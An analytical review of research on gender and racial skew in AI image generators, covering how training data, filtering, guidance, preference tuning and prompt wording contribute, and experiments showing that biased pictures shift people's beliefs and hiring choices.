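The researchers infer that the model has biases that its training data cannot fully explain. For gender, however, differences between the captions and the prompt could account for the gap. The researchers chose pictures whose captions contained "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man", while the prompt said only "person". Pictures captioned "woman" raise women's share of the sample but reveal little about whom the model associates with "person". The proper comparison would use only pictures whose captions say "person" and do not reveal gender,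 but the published figures are not enough to tell whether men make up 50% or 65% of those pictures.

The sample may also contain more women than LAION as a whole. In LAION-400M, men were 55% of the people whose gender was clear. Using that figure would reduce the gap from 15 points to about 10. The 65% is specific to this prompt, since asking for a portrait produced mostly women.

Captions are a poor explanation for the results on race. If captions mention race mainly when someone is not white, pictures captioned simply "person" would be whiter than the sample, and the generator should draw more white people than the sample contains, but it drew 16 percentage points fewer. The examples that Seshadri and colleagues print include an "African american woman mechanic" and a "young indian programmer" but no one described as white. This is consistent with such a pattern, but a few examples cannot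 establish it.

A simpler explanation is that LAION was the wrong dataset for the comparison. AlDahoul and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion XL was trained on LAION-5B. But *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the paper by the model's developers at Stability AI, states only that the base model was trained on "an internal dataset". That dataset may overlap with LAION, but its racial mix could be quite different. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the model itself added a racial or gender skew.

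### Training on balanced data

Comparing existing data with existing models cannot separate the effect of the training images from everything else that differs. A better test would be to change the data, retrain the model and measure the skew again.

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment of this kind, training more than 150 CLIP-type models, which are not image generators. They trained some on ordinary web data and others on a version with about 10% of the examples removed so that men and women were equally common and gender was no longer associated with particular occupations.

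In one test, the researchers showed a model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and asked which person had a given job. They recorded how much more often it chose one gender than the other. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, using three sets of test photographs.

| Test photographs | Ordinary data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points | 23% |
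| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means choosing one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Balancing the data reduced the gap in every set, though most of it remained. The reduction is direct evidence that associations in the training data cause some of the bias.

The remaining gap may also come from the data rather than the model's design. A model may still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. To prevent this, the researchers also balanced gender against related objects such as computers and briefcases. In other runs, these extra conditions made it harder to remove the main link between gender and occupation, probably because no selection of pictures could satisfy them all at once. The figures in the table come from models trained with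 the extra conditions, so simpler balancing might have reduced the gap further. The reductions of 12–28% are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the data's contribution.

When a picture gave no clue about gender, a model's preference for "man" or "woman" followed whichever data it was trained on last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and jobs depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. If image generators behave the same way, a short final round of training could change whom they draw for "a person" without much changing whom they draw for "an engineer".

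Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) tried the reverse in *Bias Begets Bias*, training a real but tiny image generator with balanced pictures and a biased text encoding. The training set had 12,000 pictures each of nurses, philosophers and people in general, half of them men and half women. The text encoding was an older one learned from news articles, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man".

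Women made up 59.6% of the nurses the generator drew, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of people in general. Kuchlous and colleagues take this to confirm that a biased encoding is enough to bias the output. Both occupations lean in the expected direction, but only 109 pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers were clear enough to count. A balanced generator would produce a split at least as uneven as the nurses' about one time in twenty, and the philosophers' about one time in four. The training pictures were also synthetic, and the output was only 64 pixels wide.

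They also give a mathematical argument for why encoding matters. Let d be the distance between the encodings of "nurse" and "woman nurse", T the length of the noise-removal process, and L a measure of how strongly the network reacts to a change in the encoding. If

d ≤ ε / (L√T)

then the chance of getting any particular kind of picture differs by at most ε between the two prompts. With ε at 0.1, for example, if every picture for "woman nurse" shows a woman, at least 90% of those for "nurse" must do so too, whatever the balance of the training pictures. The researchers acknowledge that two encodings would have to be extremely close to meet this condition. The proof establishes that an encoder can create a skew by itself, but not that CLIP does so in practice. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they found only a mild correlation between the bias in the encoding of a profession and the gender of the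 people drawn for it.

If an encoder does create a skew, both design and data contribute to it. Developers choose the encoder, but the encoder learned from its own training data to associate nurses with women. A skew that is absent from the generator's training images can therefore still come from unequal data used to train the encoder.

Balancing the training images may not remove the skew, even when the model is trained without text. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a diffusion model trained on equal numbers of male and female faces still generated more male ones. The paper attributes this to the model. The training involved no captions or occupations, so captions that mark exceptions and women's exclusion from particular jobs can't explain the result, but errors in classifying the generated faces could.

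Small amounts of new data can at least change which genders a trained image generator is able to draw when the prompt doesn't specify one. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024), Stable Diffusion drew only women for "nurse", but after the researchers tuned it with about 50 reference pictures, it also drew a male nurse. The paper shows sample pictures but gives no percentages, so the size of the change is unclear.

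AlDahoul and colleagues built a balanced version of Stable Diffusion XL by tuning twelve separate versions, one for each combination of gender and race, and having software pick one at random for each picture. The balance comes from that random choice, so the system does not test what a generator learns from balanced data.

None of these experiments trained a full-size image generator twice, once on ordinary web data and once on data with balanced pictures and captions, with everything else the same. Doing so would be the most direct way to measure how much of the skew in a product like Stable Diffusion comes from its data. It would also be the best way to study race, and Girrbach and colleagues recommend rebalanced data for that purpose.

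### What outsiders cannot check

Even for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, outsiders can examine only part of the training data. They can study the LAION pictures but not the ones that trained OpenAI's CLIP, and Seshadri and colleagues say they therefore cannot separate CLIP's effect from the rest. The LAION dataset has become harder to study, because it lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures, and some of those pictures have disappeared. The organization had also withdrawn the dataset from public access by the time Seshadri and colleagues published.

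Stable Diffusion XL is free to download, and its developers criticised closed models for making biases hard to assess. But they did not release its training data, so although outsiders can measure the skew in its output, they cannot calculate how much the model amplifies the skew in that data. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data or the design of its generators.

A model's output alone can sometimes rule out an explanation for its skew. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), all of Stable Diffusion XL's chief executives were men, while 78% of those generated by OpenAI's DALL·E were women. Women were 15% of the chief executives in the LAION sample, and an ordinary collection of web pictures is very unlikely to show more than three-quarters. OpenAI probably changed something, but the images alone don't show whether it was the mix of training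 pictures, the captions, the tuning or the user's prompt.

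## What do filtering, sampling, tuning and wording add?

Filtering, sampling settings, tuning and prompt wording can each change who appears in generated images. For some of these steps, researchers have changed only that step and kept the rest the same, which gives clearer evidence than comparing finished products.

### Filters that remove women

Developers filter web pictures before training, partly to keep the generator from producing sexual or violent images. Typically, a classifier scores every picture and the developer discards those above a threshold. If pictures of women exceed the threshold more often than pictures of men, women will make up a smaller share of the remaining data, even though gender is not one of the criteria.

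OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that filtering the training data increased gender imbalance in generated images. The company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, while the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

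OpenAI suggested two causes. Web pictures may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those pictures broke no rule, because the company had set the threshold to catch nearly every prohibited picture.

To measure the effect on a larger scale, OpenAI counted words in the captions. Filtering removed 14% of the mentions of "woman" and 6% of the mentions of "man". If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of the mentions to about 48%:

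86 / (86 + 94) ≈ 48%

A two-point change seems too small to turn a male majority into almost all men. Perhaps the filters removed pictures of female executives at a higher rate than other pictures of women, or the generator exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO pictures, so the difference may have been smaller than the description suggests.

OpenAI then gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made less common. If a kind of picture was four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, each picture of that kind counted four times. This reduced the change in the frequency of both words to about 1%. It did not address the imbalance that existed before filtering, nor did OpenAI intend it to.

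For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In an early trial, before OpenAI tuned the system to vary the people it drew, those people were mostly white, young and female. The trial users wrote their own requests, and many may have asked for women. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any surplus of women in an OpenAI product's images comes from instructions to diversify.

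If OpenAI's first explanation of the GLIDE result is right, women disappeared from the CEO pictures partly because the web sexualises women, which is a different inequality from their historical exclusion from running companies. Auditing the images could not separate the effects of these two inequalities.

Developers also filter for quality, often by having CLIP score how well each caption fits its picture and keeping only the pairs with high scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines this method on DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of captioned web pictures. CLIP removed some demographic groups at higher rates than others, including some that were already under-represented. LAION's creators used CLIP in the same way, so part of the imbalance between women and men in LAION could come from the filter rather than from the web.

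Other filters favour women. Developers selected pictures for the last part of Stable Diffusion's training using the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) summarises research by Taylor and colleagues showing that the predictor gives pictures of women higher scores than pictures of men. Filtering can therefore shift the gender balance in either direction, depending on what the developer selects for.

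### How guidance can exaggerate a stereotype

Once training is finished, the developer or user still has to choose settings for generating pictures. The most important one here is guidance, which pushes a picture towards its prompt at the cost of variety. At each step of removing noise, the generator makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and guidance exaggerates that difference:

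guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When the guidance weight w is 0, the generator uses only the estimate made with the prompt. If the prompt asks for an engineer, a higher w exaggerates the features that distinguish pictures of engineers from other pictures. If one difference is that pictures of engineers usually show men, a higher w will exaggerate that too.

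A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose women would be 20% of the engineers without guidance and 45% of the people in pictures of all kinds. If guidance applied to whole pictures as neatly as it does to a single step, each gender's share would be in proportion to

p × (p / q)^w

where p is its share for the prompt and q its share overall. With w at 1, women's share falls from 20% to about 7%, and with w at 2 it falls to about 2%. Real generators do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it suggests how one that had learned the right proportions could still draw almost no women engineers. The same formula would raise women's share of hairdressers. Guidance could therefore sharpen stereotypes in both directions, but it would not explain why many generators also draw too many men in jobs with no strong stereotype.

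Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested guidance on small models whose training data they controlled. One training set showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with most examples of each digit on the same colour. Another showed faces, where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. In both cases, stronger guidance produced more pictures that fitted the pattern, without any change to the models. Weak guidance could make the pattern weaker than in the training data, and strong guidance made it stronger.

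For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers varied settings other than guidance. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", they varied the number of noise-removal steps from 6 to 250. The share of lawyers who fitted the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. It kept rising well after picture quality, as measured by a model that predicts human preferences, had stopped improving. Women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77, which is a large relative change. But no setting came close to an even split, so the number of steps does not explain why this model produces so few women lawyers.

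The effect was larger in the small models. In one experiment with digits, Roos and colleagues raised the share that fitted the pattern from 46% to 74% by changing only the number of steps. They also found that adding fresh noise partway through affected the background colour only after the colour had begun to form and before it was settled. The timing may differ for gender, because gender depends on smaller features such as hair and clothing.

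The same generator can appear to reduce or increase the imbalance in its training data, depending on settings that many audits mention only in an appendix. Most comparisons between LAION and Stable Diffusion measured the generator at one setting, and nobody has shown how much of the remaining amplification would disappear with weaker guidance.

### Tuning towards what people like

Many developers tune a finished generator using human preferences. People choose which pictures they like better, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer adjusts the generator so that its pictures get higher scores from the reward model. According to Mannering and colleagues, most of the openly released generators on LMArena, a popular public ranking, have had some form of this tuning.

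Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias at the End of the Score* that the score is affected by who is in the picture, though in principle it should measure only quality. They searched for starting noise that, with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", would produce a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman. They then gradually altered the noise to raise the picture's score and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

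With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the people who did not look white at the start looked white at the end. With another, ImageReward, 76.1% did. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. People who looked white at the start nearly always still looked white at the end.

In a second test, the researchers altered the noise to lower the score instead. Most of the people who were not white stayed that way, and some others came to look Black. The direction of the change therefore depended on the score. This makes it less likely that the pictures in the first test simply drifted back to the generator's default after the researchers forced it to start with people it rarely draws.

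Abdel Magid and colleagues also had reward models score sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. For a given job, pictures of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States tended to score higher. But pictures of men scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female jobs, and the researchers did not find the reverse in majority-male jobs. Audits of the generators themselves suggest a similar mix of job stereotypes and a male default.

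However, tuning can also increase the share of women. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of HPS, and a small face generator with a third reward model, PickScore. In both cases the faces became younger and more often female. The small generator also changed many people who were not white into white people. In a separate test that altered only the starting noise of 300 pictures of faces, 61 men became women and 3 women became men.

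The researchers argue that reward models favour attractive faces because people do. In their survey, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even between two real photographs and even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The researchers then changed 40 facial features one at a time and looked at the reward models' scores. Attractiveness had the strongest link with the score in four of the five models.

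The exception was ImageReward, the model that turned so many images of women into images of men in the other study. The people who supplied its training data were told to judge accuracy, realism and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste. A score based less on looks may reflect job stereotypes more, which would partly explain why the two studies' results differ. The prompts also differed, with one study asking for workers and the other only for faces.

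*Bias at the End of the Score* also found that raising an image's score can sexualise the people in it, especially women, the gender the score favours. When the researchers raised the PickScore of pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as holding a phone, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Tuning that produces more images of women therefore doesn't always represent them better, especially if it also makes them look younger.

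*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias in video generators from the original human choices to the finished model. Two widely used collections of human preferences favoured pictures of white people, and the reward models trained on them strengthened that bias. The researchers then tuned a video generator with different reward models and prompted it to show a "person" doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or driving. The share of men rose or fell depending on whether the reward model gave higher scores to men or women.

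All three studies suggest that preference tuning tends to favour white people, while its effect on gender depends on the reward model. None of them tuned an image generator and then counted whom it drew as engineers or executives, so the effect on images of those jobs is still an inference.

### Attorneys, surgeons and the word "portrait"

Users can change the result without naming a gender. Seshadri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for attorneys with four neutral prompts:

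| Prompt | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|
| A portrait photo of an attorney | 9.4% |
| A photo of the face of an attorney | 42.8% |
| A photo of an attorney smiling | 43.1% |
| A photo of an attorney at work | 65.1% |

An audit that used only the first prompt would find that the generator almost never draws women as attorneys, while one that used only the last would find that it draws mostly women. The effect of the word "portrait" also varies. Prompts with that word produced few women here and in Roos and colleagues' test of lawyers, but "portrait photograph of a person" produced mostly women in Stable Diffusion XL. Wording made an unusually large difference for attorneys because the training pictures of them were fairly balanced. For programmers, all four wordings produced almost no women.

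The most systematic test of single words is *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital jobs by Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues. They used six openly released generators to make portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. Each prompt had either no adjective or one of four: "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". Each generator made 100 pictures for every pairing of job and wording, 15,000 in total, and the researchers judged gender by eye.

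All six generators drew every nurse as a woman, regardless of the adjective. Five of the six drew 92–100% of surgeons as men. FLUX.1-dev instead drew 77% of surgeons, 83% of hospital directors and 91% of paramedics as women, though it drew 73% of cardiologists as men. The table shows the results for hospital directors, the only leadership role in the study.

| Men among hospital directors | No adjective | "Corporate" | "Beautiful" |
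|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 97% | 89% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 84% | 76% | 74% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 72% | 25% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20% | 41% | 2% |

Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favours men and "beautiful" favours women. "Beautiful" did favour women in every generator that responded to the word, but "corporate" favoured men mainly in comparison with "beautiful". Compared with no adjective, "corporate" raised the share of male directors only in FLUX, where it also raised the share of male surgeons from 17% to 67%. It reduced the share of male directors in four other generators.

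Objects in the prompt have similarly mixed effects. Li, Chang and Chen (2026), in *How Bias Binds*, added phrases such as "wearing a pink hat" to requests for workers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the model's text encoder, "pink" is close to pictures of women, while "hat" is closer to pictures of men. On a scale where 0 is an even gender split, the added objects raised the imbalance for assistants (from 0.26 to 0.35) and secretaries (0.59 to 0.68), lowered it for mechanics (0.96 to 0.69) and nurses (0.97 to 0.63), and barely changed it for chief executives (0.91 to 0.92). Details can therefore make a particular picture more or less stereotyped, but in this test they did not increase the average imbalance across all the jobs, which was 0.69 with and without them.

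### The same job in nine languages

A prompt's language could matter because some languages build gender into job titles. The German "Arzt", for instance, is grammatically masculine and can refer to a male doctor or to doctors in general. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) tests this with 3,630 prompts in nine languages. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns for people, English and Japanese have only gendered pronouns, and Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender.

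The results don't fit the idea that grammar caused the skew, which would make it strongest in the first five languages and weakest in the last two. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), which describes a study the university ran with the Technical University of Munich, reports that switching from French to Spanish increased the bias substantially, although both languages mark gender in job titles in the same way. The pictures and captions available in each language may matter more than its grammar, but the study did not test this.

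Within a language, the plain masculine job title produced the strongest stereotypes. Neutral wording reduced them only slightly, whether it was a description such as "a person working as a doctor" or, in German, the gender star, an asterisk that makes a title cover all genders ("Ärzt*innen"). According to TU Darmstadt, neutral wording also made the pictures match the request less well.

### How far is the skew a design choice?

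When asked for a hospital director, Qwen-Image drew 100 men out of 100 and FLUX drew 20. This difference and the wide spread among 13 commercial models show that an almost entirely male result is avoidable, but they don't show which choice avoids it.

The two generators differ in their training pictures, text encoders, tuning and settings all at once. Guidance alone probably doesn't explain the differences in this study, because Stable Diffusion XL ran at a much higher guidance setting than Qwen-Image (8 against 2.5) yet was less rigid. But the scales are only roughly comparable, since some developers build guidance into the model during training. FLUX might draw more women because of its training pictures or captions, or because its developers tuned it towards attractive faces. A deliberate effort at balance seems less likely, since FLUX still drew every nurse as a woman.

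Experiments that changed one step give better evidence that design matters. OpenAI's filters made the CEO pictures more male with the same original data and training settings. Changes in sampling and starting noise altered who appeared without any new training. But some of these steps bring in social prejudice of their own, from the sexual pictures that a filter removes or the faces that raters prefer, so "data" and "design" can't be fully separated.

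Outsiders cannot take the comparison further without the training data, even for generators that anyone can download. OpenAI described the training pictures for DALL·E 3 only as a mixture of publicly available and licensed material. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that the company behind a closed product can also rewrite prompts or change settings without users knowing. Two audits of the same product a month apart may therefore not test the same system.

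A company can count the people in its generator's pictures before release, so releasing a generator that draws only male directors is in that sense a choice, wherever the skew began. Whether the skew mirrors the archive is a separate question, and to answer it for a current product, the developer would have to publish counts from the training pictures, before and after filtering, and from the output.

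## Do biased pictures change what people believe and whom they choose?

Biased pictures help sustain exclusion only if they affect the people who see them, and in experiments they do. The effects range from about three percentage points for familiar jobs to more than 30 for jobs that participants had probably never heard of. Researchers nearly always measured these effects within minutes, and none of the experiments tracked participants' later careers.

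### Looking up 22 occupations

The most careful test of beliefs used pictures from the web, before image generators were in wide use. Guilbeault and colleagues, who counted the faces in Google's image results, also ran a preregistered experiment in March 2022 with a nationally representative sample of US adults, 423 of whom completed it. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations, chosen at random from a list of 54 that included programmer, chief executive and aeronautical engineer. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a piece of text. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

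The researchers compared how far the ratings lay from zero in either direction, so a stronger link between nurses and women counted as much as a stronger link between programmers and men. Ratings in the picture group were 0.06 further from zero than in either other group. If we read the scale as the share of men minus the share of women, that is like moving from 65% men to 68%. Reading news text made practically no difference compared with the control group (0.001).

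The pictures participants uploaded were much more gendered than the text, by 0.42 on the same scale. The difference in their beliefs was only about a seventh as large, but it was much larger than average for some occupations. People who searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, and people who searched for pictures rated it at −0.62.

Across occupations, the ratings correlated strongly (0.79) with the gender of the people in the uploaded pictures. This is weak evidence that the pictures changed beliefs, because participants chose what to upload, and someone who already thinks of engineers as men may pick a picture of a man. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random.

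Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. If someone sorts faster when "man" and "science" share a key than when "woman" and "science" do, the test treats the difference as a sign of an association:

D = (average time with the unexpected pairing − average time with the expected pairing) / spread of that person's times

The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and 0.05 higher than the text group, though the 0.05 difference could be due to chance. Three days later, the picture group was still the only one that scored significantly higher than the control group.

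That follow-up is the best evidence here that an effect outlasts the session, but psychologists disagree about how reliable its test is. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive because the scores were less stable between their two studies than the ratings were. The test also measured how strongly participants associated men with science in general, so it cannot show whether their stated beliefs about programmers or chief executives lasted three days.

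According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, Kay found an effect of similar size in 2015, showing that image search results could shift people's estimates of an occupation's gender mix by about 7%.

### Six generated faces

AlDahoul and colleagues tested AI-generated pictures directly in four preregistered survey experiments with US residents. In each, participants saw six pictures, answered questions about each picture, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a uniform set from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw a varied set from versions the researchers had tuned for diversity. For each percentage, a separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

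| What participants estimated | Uniform set | Varied set | Effect of the uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people among chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change |
| Men among accountants, mathematics scientists or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher estimates |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with differing amounts of facial hair | Higher estimates |
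| Middle Eastern women who wear head covers | Six women with head covers | Three with and three without | Higher estimates |

The varied sets lowered the estimates in all four experiments compared with seeing no pictures.

Six men out of six may look like an artificially extreme set, but for these jobs it is close to what the model produces. Men were 90.7% of the accountants that Stable Diffusion XL drew in the same paper, so six pictures taken at random would all show men about 56% of the time:

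0.907⁶ ≈ 0.56

The figure is 77% for mathematics scientists and 97% for tailors. The all-white sets were less typical. Six random pictures would all show white people only about 5% of the time for chefs and 45% for dietitians. The experiment on race therefore used a stronger skew than many users would see, and still found no significant increase. Participants may already have assumed that most people in these jobs were white, which would leave less room for the pictures to raise their estimates.

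AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as less biased, but a lower estimate is not always more accurate. White people made up one in six of the people in the varied set, but they make up about three-quarters of all US workers. Someone who lowered an estimate from 75% to 60% after seeing that set could have moved further from the truth. The experiments show that pictures move beliefs towards the mix they contain, whether or not it is realistic.

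The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference, which suggests that viewers do not discount a picture simply because a machine made it. But an artist's pictures don't record real accountants either, so the comparison does not show whether people trust generated pictures as much as photographs. The researchers also chose their sample sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

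### Who looks like a financial manager?

For a third test in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men made up 85% of the results. The researchers cite a figure of only 44.3% for men of all races among financial managers in the United States.

One hundred people completed 100 rounds of a selection task. In each round, they saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had matched the photographs for age and attractiveness. Participants then saw AI-generated images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about how long people look at a picture on a phone. A control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead.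 Everyone then repeated the 100 rounds.

| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After | Before fractals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

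If appearance had made no difference, each group would have received about 17% of the choices. White men received nearly twice that before anyone saw a generated picture, so most of the preference for them predated the pictures. Seeing the pictures raised their share by 5.8 percentage points, while their share in the control group fell by 1.1 points. The difference between these changes was a little under half of the typical variation between participants (d = 0.46). The increase closed about a ninth of the gap between white men's initial share of the choices and their 85% share of the pictures.

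More than half of the white men's gain came from Asian women, whom participants had chosen second most often. Black men and women lost about a point each, but they had started low. A follow-up with a slightly different task produced the same result. The evidence that generated pictures strengthen racial beliefs about work is thinner than the evidence on gender, because both experiments dealt with one job and the AlDahoul team's experiment on chefs, dietitians and journalists found no significant rise from all-white pictures.

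### Hiring a peruker

Asking people which face in a row most likely belongs to a financial manager measures only their beliefs. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, also asked people whom they would hire.

They began by searching Google Images for "person" in the local language, from 37 countries and then, three months later, from 52. Men made up more of the results in countries with more gender inequality. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men were about 90% of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland.

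The researchers then copied those proportions in an experiment with 130 US adults. To avoid existing stereotypes, they used four jobs that few Americans know: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth dealer), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, and then saw a mock page of Google image results. The page showed 90% men for some jobs and equal numbers of men and women for others. Participants then answered the same question, said whether a man or a woman was more likely to be hired, and chose between a male and a female applicant shown in pictures.

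The table shows how often the answer was a woman. All percentages except those in the second row are approximate because they were calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Question | Pictures with 90% men | Pictures with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| Who is likelier to do the job? (before the pictures) | 36% | 39% |
| Who is likelier to do the job? (after) | 31% | 58% |
| Who is likelier to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
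| Which applicant do you choose? | 39% | 64% |

A single page of results therefore shifted people's choices by about 25 percentage points. This is a large effect, but the experiment was artificial. Participants knew almost nothing about the job or the applicants, so they had little else to base their choice on. An employer recruiting a programmer has a firm idea of what programmers are like, as well as a CV and an interview for each applicant.

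The balanced pictures caused most of the change in beliefs. The pictures with 90% men lowered the share of participants who thought a woman was more likely to do the job only from 36% to 31%, which could be chance. People already assumed that the workers were men, and these pictures did not challenge that assumption. Whether that counts as reinforcing exclusion depends on the comparison, because the male-dominated set had little effect compared with seeing no pictures but left in place an assumption that the balanced pictures weakened.

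In another experiment, with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio compared sets of pictures showing 90% men with sets showing 70% women. This time the mostly male set significantly shifted beliefs toward men, by roughly 11 points, and the mostly female set shifted them about 32 points toward women. Another 128 people saw the same sets and then chose applicants, and they chose women about 33 points more often after the mostly female pictures. So pictures can push hiring choices in either direction, and they seem able to shift any preference people have for men, at least in jobs people do not know.

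Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring in the first experiment came through changes in beliefs about who does the job. That is plausible, but participants stated those beliefs just before choosing an applicant, so to be consistent, some may have picked the applicant who fitted their earlier answer.

There is some evidence that pictures also affect beliefs and choices about familiar occupations. In their later work on age, Guilbeault and colleagues found in a preregistered experiment with 459 people that online pictures of occupations influenced both beliefs and hiring preferences.

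### Which picture goes into the brochure

In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied how people choose pictures when using image generators. They first collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva, and found that these products offered users more stereotypical than non-stereotypical content. They then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants were more likely to pick a stereotypical picture when more of the available pictures were stereotypical.

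The mix of pictures on offer explains part of the bias in people's choices. If a generator offers four pictures of an engineer and three show men, someone who picks at random will pick a man 75% of the time. But people's existing biases also contributed. When the researchers reduced the number of stereotypical pictures on offer, people's choices and beliefs both became less biased.

Telling people about the stereotypes made them correct their choices only when they considered a stereotype harmful. A single picture of a male engineer offends almost nobody, so a user may well regard it as harmless. If thousands of users each made that judgement, their brochures and websites would together contain very few women engineers.

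Biased pictures can spread without changing anyone's mind. A designer with no views about engineers can still publish a picture of a man because the image tool offered three pictures of men, and other people then see it.

### Did participants guess the aim?

People in experiments sometimes guess what answer the researchers expect and give it, and the risk of this was high in some of these studies. AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants to state the gender and race of the person in each picture before estimating the profession's make-up, which drew attention to those features. Glickman and Sharot asked participants one question 100 times, showed them a series of pictures of white men, and then asked it 100 more times. Their control group answered the question as many times but saw fractals, which contained no hint about the expected answer.

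Other designs made the purpose of the study harder to guess. Vlasceanu and Amodio told participants that the study was about professions and mixed the gender question with others about the workers' age, salary, friendliness and intelligence. In the Google experiment, each participant searched for only one kind of material and could not see how the groups differed. It is also harder for participants to deliberately adjust their results on the implicit test, which depends on reaction times, than to adjust a rating.

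Guessing the study's aim may well have enlarged some of the effects, but the pattern of results is another reason to doubt that it produced all of them. Participants who wanted to please the researchers should have raised their estimates after seeing six white faces, but there was no significant rise. The evidence from unfamiliar jobs is mixed. Pages with 90% men made beliefs about these jobs significantly more male in the experiment with 137 people, but not in the one with 130.

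### When it is reasonable to learn from pictures

Someone who has seen six accountants, all men, has some reason to think that more accountants are men. A simple rule for combining old and new evidence is

new estimate = (k × old estimate + n × share in the pictures) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of pictures, and the viewer's earlier belief counts as much as k pictures. Suppose someone thinks that 60% of accountants are men. If that belief counts as much as 20 pictures, seeing six pictures of men raises it to 69%. If it counts as much as 200, the same six pictures raise it only to 61%. On this account, pictures should affect beliefs about perukers a lot and beliefs about programmers only a little, and the experimental results are broadly consistent with this.

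Glickman and Sharot accept that people who learn from a biased AI may be updating their beliefs rationally. In another of their experiments, people estimated what share of a group of moving dots was going right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. People learned from the algorithm whether it was accurate or biased. An accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, while one that overestimated the share led them to overestimate it too.

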